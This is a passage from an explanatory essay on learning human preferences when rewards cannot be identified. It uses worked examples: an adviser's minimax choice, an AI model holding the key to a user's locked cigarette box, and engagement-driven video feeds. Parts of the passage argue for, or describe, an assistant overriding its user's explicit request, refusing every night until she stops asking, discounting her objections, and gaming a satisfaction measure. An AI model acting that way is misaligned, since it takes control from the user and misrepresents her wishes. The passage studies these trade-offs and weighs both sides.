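An observer who can't identify a single reward function can still look for an action that does tolerably well under all the remaining candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick one of these candidates arbitrarily and act as if it were true. They propose calculating the largest loss each action could cause under any candidate, then choosing the action whose largest loss is smallest.

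The adviser to the woman with the cottage could use this method, since he can't tell whether she loves the cottage or the drive there. At his discount factor of 0.9, moving to the cottage for good is worth 27 if she loves the cottage and 3 if she loves the drive, while staying in town is worth 10 either way.

| Advice | Loss if she loves the cottage | Loss if she loves the drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
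| Move to the cottage | 0 | 7 |
| Stay in town | 17 | 0 |

The adviser should tell her to move, because her loss is then at most 7. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the decision. The adviser now knows how bad his best choice could be, which he wouldn't if he had just picked one account. If a loss of 7 would be too much, he should find out more before advising her.

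But his advice depends on which accounts he includes. Her behaviour also fits an account in which she enjoys the drive even more, valuing it at 6, and values each week at the cottage at −3. Moving would be worth −21, which is 31 less than staying. If he takes this account seriously, the safest advice is to stay in town. There are even more extreme accounts on both sides, so he has to set a limit. Lazzati and Metelli do so by assuming all rewards lie between 0 and 1. But no limit helps much if the remaining accounts include a reward function and its exact reverse, as the friend found when he considered tossing a coin over the bank card.

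### The key to a locked box

Suppose an AI assistant holds the key to a box in which its user has locked her cigarettes. At midnight she asks it to open the box. If her present wish reflects what she values, opening it gains her 2. If not, it loses her 10. Keeping the box shut counts as 0. With a probability p that the wish reflects what she values, opening is worth

2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

so the assistant should open the box only if p is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

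Like the man at the bar, she could be either present-biased or unimaginative, so the assistant can't work out p from her behaviour and has to rely on assumptions about people. Suppose 95 percent of users' requests reflect what they value. Of the users whose requests don't, 30 percent lock the thing away beforehand. Of those whose requests do, only 2 percent lock it away, by mistake. Then, for a user who has locked her box, the odds that her request reflects what she values are 0.95 × 0.02 to 0.05 × 0.3, so p is about 0.56 and the assistant should refuse. But if people often underestimate future pleasures, and the share who lock things away by mistake is 20 percent instead of 2, p is about 0.93 and the assistant should open the box. The decision depends on how common this error is, which is a normative assumption.

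The assistant should also allow for being wrong about these figures. If it estimates p at 0.9, but there is a one in five chance that its model of people is worthless and p is really 0.5, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is just too low to justify opening the box. The probability required also depends on the stakes. If the box held medicine and opening it could gain her 50, the assistant should open it whenever p is above 1/6.

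The assistant may also be able to wait before deciding whether to open the box. If an hour's delay would show what she really values, waiting is worth 2p minus the harm from the delay. With p at 0.9, opening immediately is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth up to 1.8. So even an assistant that is sure enough to open the box should wait if the harm from the delay is less than 1.

### A machine that overrides its user

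Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that dividing a policy into a planner and rewards also gives a way to define what it means for a machine to override someone's preferences. Suppose the assistant refuses every night until the woman stops asking. It could say that it has cured a bias and left her values unchanged, while she could say that it has worn her down and given her different values. By their theorem, her new behaviour fits both descriptions, so the assistant can't use her silence to show that it was right.

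Her protests cannot correct the assistant either. If it has decided that she is irrational at midnight, it expects her to object and does not treat her objections as evidence against its view, even though she would object in the same way if she had been right all along. An assistant that judges itself by how satisfied she is afterwards has a further problem, because it can do well by making her easier to satisfy.

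Machines can also go wrong by giving people what their behaviour suggests they want. In "The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan consider a company that wants to make its platform's users better off but sees only how much they use it. They argue that even this company can go wrong, because people often choose on impulse what they don't want on reflection.

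A platform might offer a user either of two video feeds. On the first, she has a 1/4 chance of stopping after each video, so she watches 4 on average. Each video is worth 1 to her, and the time it takes would be worth 0.5 to her elsewhere, so an average session leaves her 2 better off. The second feed is harder to leave. Her chance of stopping after each video is only 1/20, so she watches 20 on average, but each is worth 0.3, so she ends up 4 worse off. If the platform measures value by viewing, it will rate the second feed five times as good. If she realises what is happening and deletes the app, it will infer that she has suddenly lost interest in videos.

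The platform could learn more by offering her a daily limit or asking her the next morning whether she was glad she had watched, because it would then not be counting her being unable to stop as enjoyment.

### Whether to defer to the user

The assistant has strong reasons to do as its user asks. She may know something it doesn't, such as that the box also holds her neighbour's spare key. If the assistant wrongly opens the box, she can give the box's key to someone stricter next time, but she may have no way to change its mind after a wrong refusal. A friend with mistaken ideas about people can mistreat a few acquaintances, whereas an assistant with a million users repeats the mistake with all of them. Refusing also prevents her from learning by experience, as happened to the man whose friend never returned his card.

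The case against deferring is that she made two conflicting requests. At noon she told the assistant to keep the box shut, so opening it when she asks at midnight overrules her earlier instruction. If the assistant opens the box whenever she asks, she also loses the ability to bind herself. The platform with the second feed defers to its users at every click, and this leaves them worse off.

These arguments support refusing only because she locked the box herself. If she hadn't, p would be about 0.96 under the first set of assumptions above, and the assistant should let her smoke. Someone who thinks people in general are short-sighted has no comparable evidence about her.

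The assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by asking the woman at noon how it should treat a midnight request to open the box. She might tell it to open the box in an emergency, after a night's sleep, or whenever she can explain what has changed. But she still sets these terms at noon, and if she says at midnight that they were a mistake, the assistant again needs a probability that it can't get from her behaviour. It can still treat the two possible errors differently, because wrongly refusing harms her by 2 and wrongly opening the box harms her by 10.
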